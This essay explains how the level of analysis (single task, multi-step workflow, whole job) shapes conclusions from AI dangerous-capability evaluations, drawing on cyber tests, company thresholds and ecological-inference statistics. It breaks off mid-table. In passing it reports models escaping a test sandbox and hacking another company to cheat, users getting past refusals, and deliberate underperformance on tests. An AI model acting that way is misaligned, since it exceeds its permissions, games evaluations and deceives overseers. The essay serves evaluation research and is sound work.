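# How the Unit of Analysis Changes the Conclusions of AI Dangerous Capability Evaluations

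## What dangerous capability evaluations measure, and at what level

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause serious harm or help a person cause it. Most of these tests concern cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Some concern systems that could take over the work of AI research. The testers give the system a problem, such as finding the flaw in a piece of software, and the tools the test allows, then score the result.

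*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies three main methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Automated tests run in bulk with little supervision. One of them, LAB-Bench, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on scientific literature, figures and DNA sequences. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the system by hand for dangerous output. In human uplift trials, people attempt a task with the system's help, and researchers measure how well the person and system do together.

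CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm." An impressive skill may not meet that definition. A model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges or fissile material, so for most people the real obstacles remain. The same explanation may be quite useful to a state that already has the centrifuges.

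### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

Developers test their own models before release and publish some of the results, and governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations that focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

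US arrangements for testing AI models are unsettled. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability before release, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). A month later the government had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the NIST center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, however, the center released a draft guide to measuring uplift, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened to public comment ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

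The third group is independent evaluators, such as the research organizations METR and Apollo Research. They depend on developers for access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get little of it. Many can only send the model questions and read its answers, without seeing its internal workings, and they have days for work that could use weeks. Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

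The results inform decisions about whether a company can safely release a model, or whether a government should require tighter control over who can use it. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a harmful release, while an overly strict test restricts useful models and makes people less likely to trust the next warning.

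### Ability and inclination

Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a system could do harm. Researchers separately test whether it would choose to, which they call propensity. The forum post *thinking about propensity evaluations* gives the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. It had a low propensity to produce harmful content and usually refused requests for it, but it was still capable of producing such content and did so once users found prompts that got around the refusals. Capability evaluations therefore test what a model can do if it doesn't refuse, since a determined user may get past the refusals and a thief with a copy of the model may be able to train them away.

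A model can also be disposed to take dangerous actions that it lacks the ability to carry out. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag et al., 2026) found that models under pressure frequently chose high-risk tools although they could not carry out such actions unaided. In other cases, the disposition and the ability are both present. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their isolated test environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to obtain information that helped them cheat on the test. This took both considerable hacking ability and a disposition to use it in ways nobody had asked for, and a high score on hacking puzzles would have been evidence only of the ability.

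### Threat pathways, elicitation and uplift

A threat pathway is the sequence of steps by which a capability would lead to a specified harm. Which capabilities matter depends on the actor in the pathway. Gekker and colleagues consider a software developer at a power plant or similar facility who uses an AI system to attack it. This person already knows the network and has access to it, so a model's ability to research targets from outside adds almost nothing. The insider lacks the skill of getting from one compromised machine to the next, which security specialists call lateral movement. For a criminal on another continent, the outside research might be the hard part, so the same test score would carry different weight in the two cases.

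Elicitation is the work testers do to get a system's best performance, such as improving prompts, adding tools, training it further or allowing it more computation. Results can depend heavily on this work, so readers can conclude little from a model's failure without knowing how hard the testers tried. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which is to approximate what a capable adversary could extract from the model. The developer therefore tests at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software, on a version that almost never refuses. It still treats any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling," because techniques keep improving after the test. Similarly, AISI found that performance in its simulated network attacks was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model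 reads and writes) per attempt.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they already had. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

Here HAI is the performance of people working with the system and H is their performance without it. If 5% of unaided volunteers complete a task and 20% of those who use the model do, U is 4. The unaided group should have web search and the other tools they would normally use, or the comparison will overstate the model's effect. A third arm, in which the system works alone, shows whether the people contributed anything or only passed on its answer.

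When nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a new capability that warrants the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, however, chance could easily produce infinite uplift, for example if none of ten unaided volunteers succeeded and one of ten assisted volunteers did. The ratio also doesn't reflect absolute success rates. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 gives the same U as a rise from 20% to 80%, though a government would hardly respond to both in the same way.

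### A puzzle, an intrusion and a month's work

None of these definitions specifies how much work a test should cover. A unit of analysis is what a conclusion is about. The three units that matter most for AI capabilities are the atomic task, the composed workflow and the whole role. Computer security has examples of all three.

An atomic task is a short, self-contained test of one skill, with its own starting state and its own score. In a typical exploitation puzzle, the testers give the model a program that contains a security flaw. Exploiting the flaw reveals a hidden piece of text, the "flag," and the model passes by submitting it. Security professionals have long held "capture the flag" competitions with puzzles like this. The solver has everything needed to complete the task, starts without the effects of any earlier mistake, and knows that there is a flaw to find.

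A composed workflow is a sequence of dependent steps that must all succeed to produce a stated outcome. In a network intrusion, for example, the attacker gets a foothold on one machine, explores what it connects to, steals credentials, uses them to reach other machines, and ends in control of the whole network. To test this, AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones," with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Individual steps may resemble puzzles, but each one starts from the situation the earlier steps left. An attacker who overlooks a password early on won't have it when a locked server requires it later, and a clumsy move can close off a route. The attacker also has to work out what the next step is.

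A whole role is the open-ended work a person in a job does over weeks or months, including deciding what to do. A security engineer, for example, might spend the first week of a month judging which handful of two hundred new vulnerability reports matter to the company. The second week might go to a practice intrusion against the company's own network, which is itself a composed workflow. Then a suspected breach interrupts the planned work. A product team refuses to take its service offline for a repair, so someone has to persuade it, and in the last week the engineer learns that an earlier repair broke something else. The month includes many puzzles and several workflows, but nobody supplies a list of them, and there is no flag to find at the end. The criminal counterpart would be a member of an extortion gang who picks the victims, keeps the gang's servers running, negotiates payment and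 evades the police.

Evaluators mostly work on the first two units. Gekker and colleagues list evaluation scopes ranging from a specific sub-capability to a complete cyber operation, all of them smaller than a job.

Tasks and workflows differ in whether later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, while workflows and roles differ in who sets the goal. Length doesn't distinguish any of them, since a hard puzzle can take an expert longer than an easy intrusion does. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that the length of the tasks models can complete in its "narrow cyber suite" was doubling every few months, but longer tasks are not necessarily broader.

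### The unit scored, the unit sampled and the unit claimed

An evaluation can involve more than one of these units, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion. The scored unit is whatever receives a mark. The sampled unit is whatever the evaluators take several examples of to represent the rest. The claimed unit is what the conclusion is about.

Evaluators have some freedom in how they score a task. Gekker and colleagues note that a model that gets 90% of a procedure right but fails at the last step scores zero under pass-or-fail marking, and gets most of the credit if each part is marked. They do not call either method correct. Pass-or-fail marking makes sense if the worry is a model acting alone, because only complete success does damage. If the worry is a model helping a human attacker, marking each part is more informative, because a partial solution may be exactly what that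 person was missing.

The sampled unit is easier to overlook. If testers run a model ten times against one simulated network, they have sampled ten attempts but only one network. Ninety more attempts would give a more precise estimate of the success rate on that network, but no information about how the rate varies between networks. NIST AI 800-3, a 2026 publication on the statistics of AI testing, draws a related distinction. According to a summary by the trade news site ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, generalized accuracy is estimated performance across the broader population of similar questions, and the two need different calculations.

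An evaluation's claim usually covers more than what was sampled or scored. After the model succeeded on a simulated network, AISI concluded that it could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given access to the network. AISI carefully qualified this conclusion, noting that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Even so, the conclusion is about a class of company systems, and the evidence came from a single simulated one. A claim that the model could do the work of a professional hacker would have gone up a whole level, to a role that AISI had neither sampled nor scored.

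### Two scores for one model

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. It succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles, when no model had solved any of them before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. A reader might judge the original model a reliable expert attacker from the puzzle score alone, or an erratic one from its 3 in 10 result alone.

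Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 73% is an average over many separate puzzles, each with a fresh start, and it describes how often the model exercises a particular skill when testers isolate that skill and set it up. The 3 in 10 is the share of attempts in which the model completed a long chain of dependent steps on one network. A security team can use the first figure to judge whether the model could help an attacker past a difficult technical obstacle, but the second is much more relevant to whether the model could take over a poorly defended network unattended.

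The model's success rate on individual puzzles also can't be converted into its success rate on the full 32-step task by simple arithmetic. If each step were an independent expert-level puzzle with a 73% chance of success, the chance of completing all 32 would be 0.73^32, or about 1 in 24,000. The model's actual completion rate was thousands of times higher, but still less than half its rate on the puzzles.

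## Fixing the claim before choosing the test

Mythos Preview's scores on puzzles and on the simulated network are evidence for different claims, so an evaluator should write the claim as a full sentence and work out its unit of analysis before choosing a test. An evaluator who starts from a convenient set of puzzles will be tempted to claim whatever the score seems to support.

The unit of analysis depends on what would have to happen for the claim to be true. "The model can exploit known flaws in web browsers" is about a task, because it is true if the model produces working exploits. "The model can take over a small company's network" is about a workflow, because it is true only if a series of dependent steps ends in control of the network. "The model can replace a penetration tester" (someone companies pay to attack their own systems) is about a role. That role has no single end product,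 so an evaluator would have to watch the model over many assignments.

A claim about a model working alone needs a different test from a claim about a person using it. Adding words like "many," "any" or "fully" to a claim doesn't change its unit of analysis, but the claim then needs much more evidence.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how much can depend on small words. It sets two danger levels, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

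OpenAI's definition of Critical joins two conditions with "or," and they have different units of analysis. The first concerns exploiting flaws. Exploiting a single flaw is close to an atomic task, though a hard one, and the word "many" makes the condition a claim about a large population of such tasks. The second concerns carrying out an attack, which is a composed workflow because a person still supplies the goal. A model can therefore officially be Critical when nobody has shown that it can carry out an attack.

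### Thresholds in company frameworks and in law

Companies' thresholds increasingly matter outside the companies that wrote them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, safety frameworks with such thresholds became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The table sorts OpenAI's thresholds and the main ones in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) by unit of analysis.

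| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Workflow, done by a person |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle with no human | Workflow |
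| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Workflow or task |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carry out a novel attack from start to finish | Task or workflow |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Help as much as a strong mid-career engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Role |
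| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Role or rate of progress |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Workflow, done by a person |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | Stand in for the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would need to design and deploy a new agent | Workflow, worded partly as a role |
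| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or double the rate of AI progress | Role or rate of progress |

The OpenAI wording dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. On September 1, OpenAI still applied the same two conditions for Critical cyber capability.

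Only the cyber thresholds include a version that separate tasks could test directly. For the other thresholds, a puzzle or multiple-choice score is at best indirect evidence. Most of the biology thresholds also concern what people achieve with the model's help, so testing the model alone covers only part of the claim.

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons shows how a developer can make a role claim easier to test. "Replace a world-leading specialist" would be almost impossible to assess, because specialists do many things. Anthropic narrows the claim to one project, in which a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy an agent instead of having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred people in the world. This workflow is still very demanding, but it has a definite end.

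Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has thresholds for AI research at the same two levels as Anthropic's. One concerns a model that can automate the work of any team of AI researchers at Google at a comparable cost, and the other concerns AI progress that has become substantially faster than in the past. The EU's code of practice is less specific: it lists harms, such as making it much easier to build and use biological weapons, but developers define their own capability levels. An evaluator working under the code therefore has to choose the unit as well as the test.

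### From one junior researcher to the whole research staff

Anthropic has changed the unit it uses to define its threshold for AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the lower of two thresholds at fully automating the job of a junior, remote-only researcher at the company. This was a claim about a role, and it was fairly concrete because the company employs such researchers and knows what they do.

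The higher threshold was a rate of progress. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, computing power for training grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements after training contributed a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give roughly 35-fold progress a year. A model would cross the threshold if it led to two such years of progress in one year, or about 1,000-fold (35²).

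In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the junior-researcher threshold, but added that ruling this out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy. Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses the automated-research threshold if it could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that was likely caused by automation also meets the threshold.

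Acceleration here means progress at double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Growth compounds, so if normal progress is 9-fold a year, doubling the rate makes it 81-fold. Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

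A July clarification shows that the rate of progress is an ambiguous unit. Suppose progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI tools, perhaps because of a chip shortage, but AI keeps it at the usual 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate relative to what it would have been. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall trend has not accelerated and there may be no reason to expect it to. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

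The claim that a model can replace an entire research staff is much stronger than the claim that it can replace the most junior member. A model could do all of the most junior researcher's work and still fall short of the 2026 threshold. Anyone comparing an Anthropic statement from 2025 with one from late 2026 has to check which threshold each one refers to before concluding anything about the models.

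### Ruling in and ruling out

Ruling a capability in means showing that a system has it, and ruling it out means showing that the system lacks it. Often the evidence supports neither conclusion. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra, but did not yet say that Astra had it. The table gives the evidence that each kind of conclusion needs.

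| Unit | Ruled in by | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Success on fresh examples, without hints | Repeated failure after strong elicitation, on a test known to work |
| Workflow | One well-documented end-to-end success, for that setting | Failure, after strong elicitation, at a necessary step with no substitute |
| Role | Doing the open-ended work over weeks or months, including deciding what to do | Failure at a duty that the job cannot be reorganized to avoid |
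| Rate of progress | Acceleration that AI plausibly caused | No acceleration, either observed or expected |

Each entry has conditions attached because, without them, it is easy to construct a case in which the conclusion is wrong.

**Tasks.** A model may succeed because it has memorized the answer. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test, which the company then built from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed its predecessor on these, and in the process it found and used two unreported flaws, which it could hardly have memorized.

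A failed test can also mislead, because the model may have refused or the test machine may have been broken. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore required testers to check that a bad result came from the model and not from the test. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI's policy is to find a way to elicit the real ability or else assume a cautious upper bound.

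**Workflows.** When Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, it showed that it could take over that one simulated network. If a defender disconnected the attacker at the first alarm, the model might fail every time, yet the original result would still stand. The claim therefore needs to specify the setting. Documenting any help also matters, because a tester who gives a hint or restarts a crashed server halfway through has done one of the steps. Reliability is a separate matter, because one success in ten attempts shows that the model can complete the task, just as nine in ten would.

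Passing every step separately does not show that a model can complete the whole workflow. Suppose testers cut an intrusion into 32 puzzles and a model solves them all. In each puzzle, the testers have already put the stolen password where the model needs it and told the model which machine to attack. Left to run the whole intrusion, the model might never pick up the password, or might waste its budget on the wrong machine. The perfect score shows only that the model can solve each puzzle as set up, though it does mean an evaluator can no longer rule out the intrusion by pointing to a step the model can't do.

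A failed step is stronger evidence, provided the step is really needed. Suppose a model never manages to exploit the flaw in a company's mail server. In a real attack, where the mail server isn't the only way in, it could still get into the network by guessing a weak password or tricking an employee into revealing one. If the claim is about a model helping people, those people may be able to do the step themselves. Bad advice on growing bacteria won't stop a team that includes a microbiologist. If performance is still rising when the computing budget runs out, as it was in AISI's network tests, failure within that budget doesn't rule out success with a larger one.

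An evaluator can also try to rule out a workflow by running it and watching the model fail. This avoids the question of which steps are necessary, but it takes many runs. A model with a true success rate of 26% will fail ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.74^10 is roughly 0.05. An attacker may need only one success, and ten failures don't rule out a model that succeeds 20% of the time.

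**Roles.** A model could complete every assignment a software team gives it for a month without doing the whole job, because a manager still decides what needs doing, spots the urgent problems and sends back bad work. Treating those completed workflows as the whole job overstates what the model can do. The opposite mistake is to treat the job as fixed. A model that loses track of a project after a day looks incapable of a month's work, but it could do that work if a company split it into day-long pieces and had another copy of the model keep the notes.

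The rate of progress might double because a company bought far more chips, with AI contributing little. It might also stay flat while AI does most of the research, if other things are slowing the field down. Evidence of a flat rate rules out acceleration, but an evaluator can learn very little from it about what the models can do.

### What OpenAI ruled in

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had Critical capability, less than a month after saying it could not rule this out. The decisive evidence included expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them so that opening a file let it run commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it chained several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

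These successes against difficult targets are good evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. The published results don't include a novel attack carried out from start to finish against a defended organization, so the Critical rating doesn't imply that Astra can run one. OpenAI didn't need to show that it could, because meeting either condition is enough for the rating.

Even on exploits, the claim is wider than the examples. The threshold covers "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described two in detail. The threshold also requires the model to work "without human intervention," but the announcement describes Astra working "without a person guiding each step," which would allow occasional intervention. OpenAI did not say how much the experts running the tests had steered the model, so readers can't tell whether this difference matters.

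### Inability arguments and proxy tasks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which holds that the system couldn't cause the harm even if it or its user tried. OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that could show that a misaligned model is safe. Anthropic expects that the case against sabotage by its models may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations."

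Testers can't have a model build a biological weapon to see whether it is able to, so they rely on proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. The reasoning has three steps:

1. A model that could cause the harm would be able to do the proxy task.
2. This model cannot do the proxy task, even with strong elicitation.
3. Therefore, this model could not cause the harm.

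The argument works in only one direction. If the model passes the proxy, it may or may not be able to cause the harm.

Anthropic's 2025 policy used such a proxy for AI research. It treated both research thresholds as ruled out if a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, on the assumption that any model able to replace a researcher could do them. This assumption is plausible, and the test takes far less work than a trial of a whole job. Once a model passed, Anthropic planned to start testing for the full thresholds, because the proxy could no longer rule them out.

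The first step of the argument is usually the weakest. OpenAI tests whether models can supply sensitive information at five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release. A model that does badly on these questions probably can't guide a novice through the process, but it might answer difficult written questions poorly and still be good at working out from a description why an experiment went wrong. If the novice lacks that practical help, the model can be dangerous despite failing the test.

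To guard against this, Anthropic's 2025 policy required more than a low score. The company had to make a compelling case that it had identified every important threat pathway. It also had to show that the model still failed under strong elicitation and forecast whether results would improve before the next round of tests.

OpenAI's procedure relies heavily on automated proxies. If a model stays below preset scores on them, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive," such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework gives no details of the tests, so a reader has to read the reports published with each model to judge whether a proxy fits its threshold.

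### When models pass the proxies

Critics of inability arguments object, with good evidence, that models now fail fewer of the tests these arguments rely on. Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that a model could automate a junior researcher, and Astra got every point available on ExploitBench. This happens partly because a proxy rules out a harm most convincingly when it is much easier than the harm, and improving models pass the easy proxies first. The easy proxies are convincing because a model that can't do the easy task surely can't do the hard one.

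Evaluators can write harder tests, as OpenAI did with its 20 recent flaws. But the more closely a proxy matches the real task, the more it costs and the less certain it is that a dangerous model would pass it. A model might fail an extremely hard exploitation puzzle and still break into many companies with easier methods. OpenAI's harder tests were very useful for ruling Astra in but would have been much less useful for ruling it out.

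The better reply is that a developer can act responsibly without ruling a capability out. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected this might happen well before any model was demonstrably close. OpenAI did something similar with its Astra model in August, pausing internal work on it that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported that OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28.

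Precaution of this kind is expensive, so a developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to read its tests as more reassuring than they are. Precaution also leaves open whether the model has the capability. Anthropic responded to its difficulties with Claude Opus 4.6 by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage, so that the case for safety would not depend only on a subjective judgment that the model couldn't do a researcher's job. Changing the argument this way is sensible, but it means no longer trying to prove that the model can't do the job.

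Even after a model passes tests of each step in a workflow, evaluators can still argue that it is unable to complete the workflow, because it may fail when it has to do all the steps together. To support that argument, they have to run the whole workflow, with enough trials and elicitation for failure to be evidence of inability. Until they do, they can conclude only that they cannot rule out the capability, which does not mean that anyone has observed it.

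## What statistics knows about inference between levels

Judging a workflow from scores on its separate steps is a cross-level inference, a conclusion about one unit of analysis drawn from data on another. Political scientists have faced a version of this problem for about a century. Ballots are secret, so researchers know how each district voted but not how each person did, and must infer individual behavior from the totals. They call this ecological inference because the data describe the environments people live in. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) notes that economists have the same problem with regional sales figures, as do public health researchers when agencies release results only by census area to protect privacy.

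This research is about people and places. Any lesson it holds for AI evaluation is an analogy that the statisticians did not draw themselves.

### Robinson's census correlations

Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, a 1950 sociology paper, showed how much a correlation can depend on the level at which it is calculated. Robinson used the 1930 US census to correlate illiteracy with race, and then with foreign birth, among people aged ten and over. He did this across individuals, then across the 48 states, then across the Census Bureau's nine regions. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

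| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black, or the share of residents who are Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born, or the share of residents who are foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The illiteracy rate was 16% among Black Americans and 3% among white Americans. That gap is large, but 84% of Black Americans could read, so race was a poor predictor of any one person's literacy. The regional figure of 0.946, seen alone, could lead a reader to think that race almost determined whether someone could read.

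The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy is even reversed, from positive among individuals to negative among states. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the country. But states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, probably because immigrants tended to settle in the industrial North, where schooling was better than in the South. Concluding from the state figures that immigrants were more literate than other Americans would be an example of the ecological fallacy, the assumption that a relation found among groups also holds among their members.

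Robinson traced the problem to regional totals, which don't show how many people were both Black and illiterate. In New England, 76,000 of the 6.7 million people counted were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. These totals would be the same whether every Black resident could read or none could. In fact, 4,000 Black residents couldn't read, but that number can't be calculated from the totals. The individual correlation depends on it, while the regional correlation depends only on the totals.

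Robinson also worked out exactly how the correlations are related. Rearranged, the formula is:

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, r_e is the correlation between areas (the ecological one), and r_w is the average correlation among people within the same area. The two η terms measure how much each trait clusters by area. Each is 0 if the trait is equally common in every area and 1 if, in each area, either everyone has the trait or no one does.

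Suppose both η terms for foreign birth are 0.2, a made-up but plausible value. The between-area part is then 0.04 × −0.619, or about −0.025. The actual total is 0.118, so the within-area part must be about 0.143, which makes r_w about 0.15. The strong negative correlation between regions hardly affects the total because most of the variation in who can read is among people in the same region.

The formula also explains why the correlations grew when Robinson combined states into regions. Averaging over a bigger area removes more of the differences between individuals, and the resulting averages fall closer to a straight line. Robinson concluded that researchers could not substitute ecological correlations for individual ones. His examples are somewhat extreme, since county figures would have kept much more of the detail, but the algebra holds for areas of any size.

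### Recovering individual behavior from totals

In 1953, Duncan and Davis showed that totals set limits on the rates within groups. If all 76,000 Black residents of New England had been illiterate, the other 168,000 illiterate people would have been white, so white illiteracy was at least 2.5%. If every illiterate person had been white, the rate would have been 3.7%, so that was the maximum. The true rate was 3.6%. For Black residents, the same method gives a range of 0% to 100%. This method of bounds assumes only that the totals are right, but it often gives wide ranges, especially for small groups.

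Goodman proposed a way to get a single number the same year. McCue, in *Foundations of the EI Method*, describes it as a linear regression across electoral districts. In terms of percentages, the equation is:

T = β_b X + β_w (1 − X)

T is the share of a district's residents who vote for a candidate, X is the share who belong to group b, and the two β terms are the rates of support in group b and among everyone else. Fitting a line to data from many districts estimates both rates. The method assumes that a group's rate of support does not depend on the group's share of the district. If members of a group vote differently where they are the majority, the estimates can be badly wrong.

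King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, gives a case where Goodman's method produced impossible estimates. Fulton County, Georgia, which includes much of Atlanta, records whether each registered person voted, so King could check estimates from its 289 precincts against the true figures. The method estimated that −20% of people who had stayed home in the 1992 election voted in 1994. For people who had voted in 1992, it estimated 67%, although the bounds from the precinct totals showed that the figure could not be above 59%. The regression line fitted the precinct totals very well, so a good fit did not show that the estimates were right.

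*Ecological Regression and Voting Rights* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 1990) examined the use of such methods in court. The statistician David Freedman later worked with colleagues on an alternative, the neighborhood model, which assumes that people in the same area behave alike whichever group they belong to. Suppose there are two districts of equal size. Group b makes up 20% of the first, where turnout is 30%, and 80% of the second, where turnout is 60%. Goodman's method puts turnout at 70% in group b and 20% among everyone else. The neighborhood model puts it at 54% and 36%. Both pairs of estimates match the district totals exactly, so we can't tell from the totals which pair is right.

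King's own method combined the bounds with a statistical model. Each precinct has its own pair of rates, and its totals limit which pairs are possible. King assumed that these pairs cluster around a single peak in a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%. The basic version also assumes that the rates are unrelated to the makeup of the precinct and that precincts don't influence one another. In Fulton County the method worked well even though the rates were strongly related to precinct makeup. It estimated that 57% of the 1992 voters and 4.4% of the nonvoters had voted in 1994, while the true figures were 56% and 6.3%.

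In a critical 1998 review, Freedman and three colleagues objected that King's method succeeded on some data sets and failed on others, and that its diagnostic checks did not reliably distinguish its successes from its failures. King replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999) that the reviewers had raised interesting issues, but he also accused them of misrepresentation.

One of King's examples supports the reviewers on the diagnostics. King applied the method to literacy in 2,933 counties in 1910 and found that the model clearly did not fit. Dropping the roughly two-thirds of counties where less than 5% of residents were Black fixed the fit. Yet King noted that the estimates from the badly fitting model were also close to the truth, and in some ways closer, but a researcher without the true figures could not have known this.

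Later work has been more cautious. *Ignoramus Ignorabimus On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference* (2008) accepts that statistical techniques can't test the assumptions behind these methods, but argues that researchers can still put limits on the likely error. King and others returned to bounds in *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, which loosens the assumptions and gives a range instead of a single estimate. To check the method, they collected 8,430 data sets with known answers, compared with about a dozen available to earlier researchers.

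King advised in 1997 that the best approach is "always to get better data," because knowing what individuals did would remove the problem. AI evaluators can often follow this advice, although election researchers often can't.

### From parts to wholes

Most AI evaluations involve the opposite inference from the one Robinson's readers made, from results for the parts to a conclusion about the whole. Assuming that what holds for the members or parts also holds for the group or whole is called the atomistic fallacy. Robinson's figures illustrate this too. Immigrants were more often illiterate, but an official who therefore expected states with many immigrants to have the most illiteracy would have been wrong.

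An effect or success rate can also be higher for a whole system than results for its parts suggest. Suppose a vaccine halves each person's risk of catching a disease from an infected neighbor. If most of a town takes it, the disease may stop spreading, and cases may fall by far more than half. A trial that followed individuals one at a time would miss this. Similarly, a model that fails half of its exploitation puzzles might nearly always get into a network that has ten separate weaknesses, since it needs to exploit only one.

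Public health researchers who reanalyzed Robinson's study accepted its calculations but objected to the emphasis on individual-level data that followed, according to Harvard Medical School. Although group data can mislead about individuals, individual data may not be enough to understand groups. Likewise, in AI evaluation, a thousand puzzle results can be weaker evidence about intrusions than ten attempts at a complete intrusion.

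### Simpson's paradox

Combining results can reverse a comparison even when the unit stays the same. In this reversal, called Simpson's paradox, one option does better in every subgroup but worse overall. The invented example below compares two models on two kinds of hacking task.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76 of 100 |
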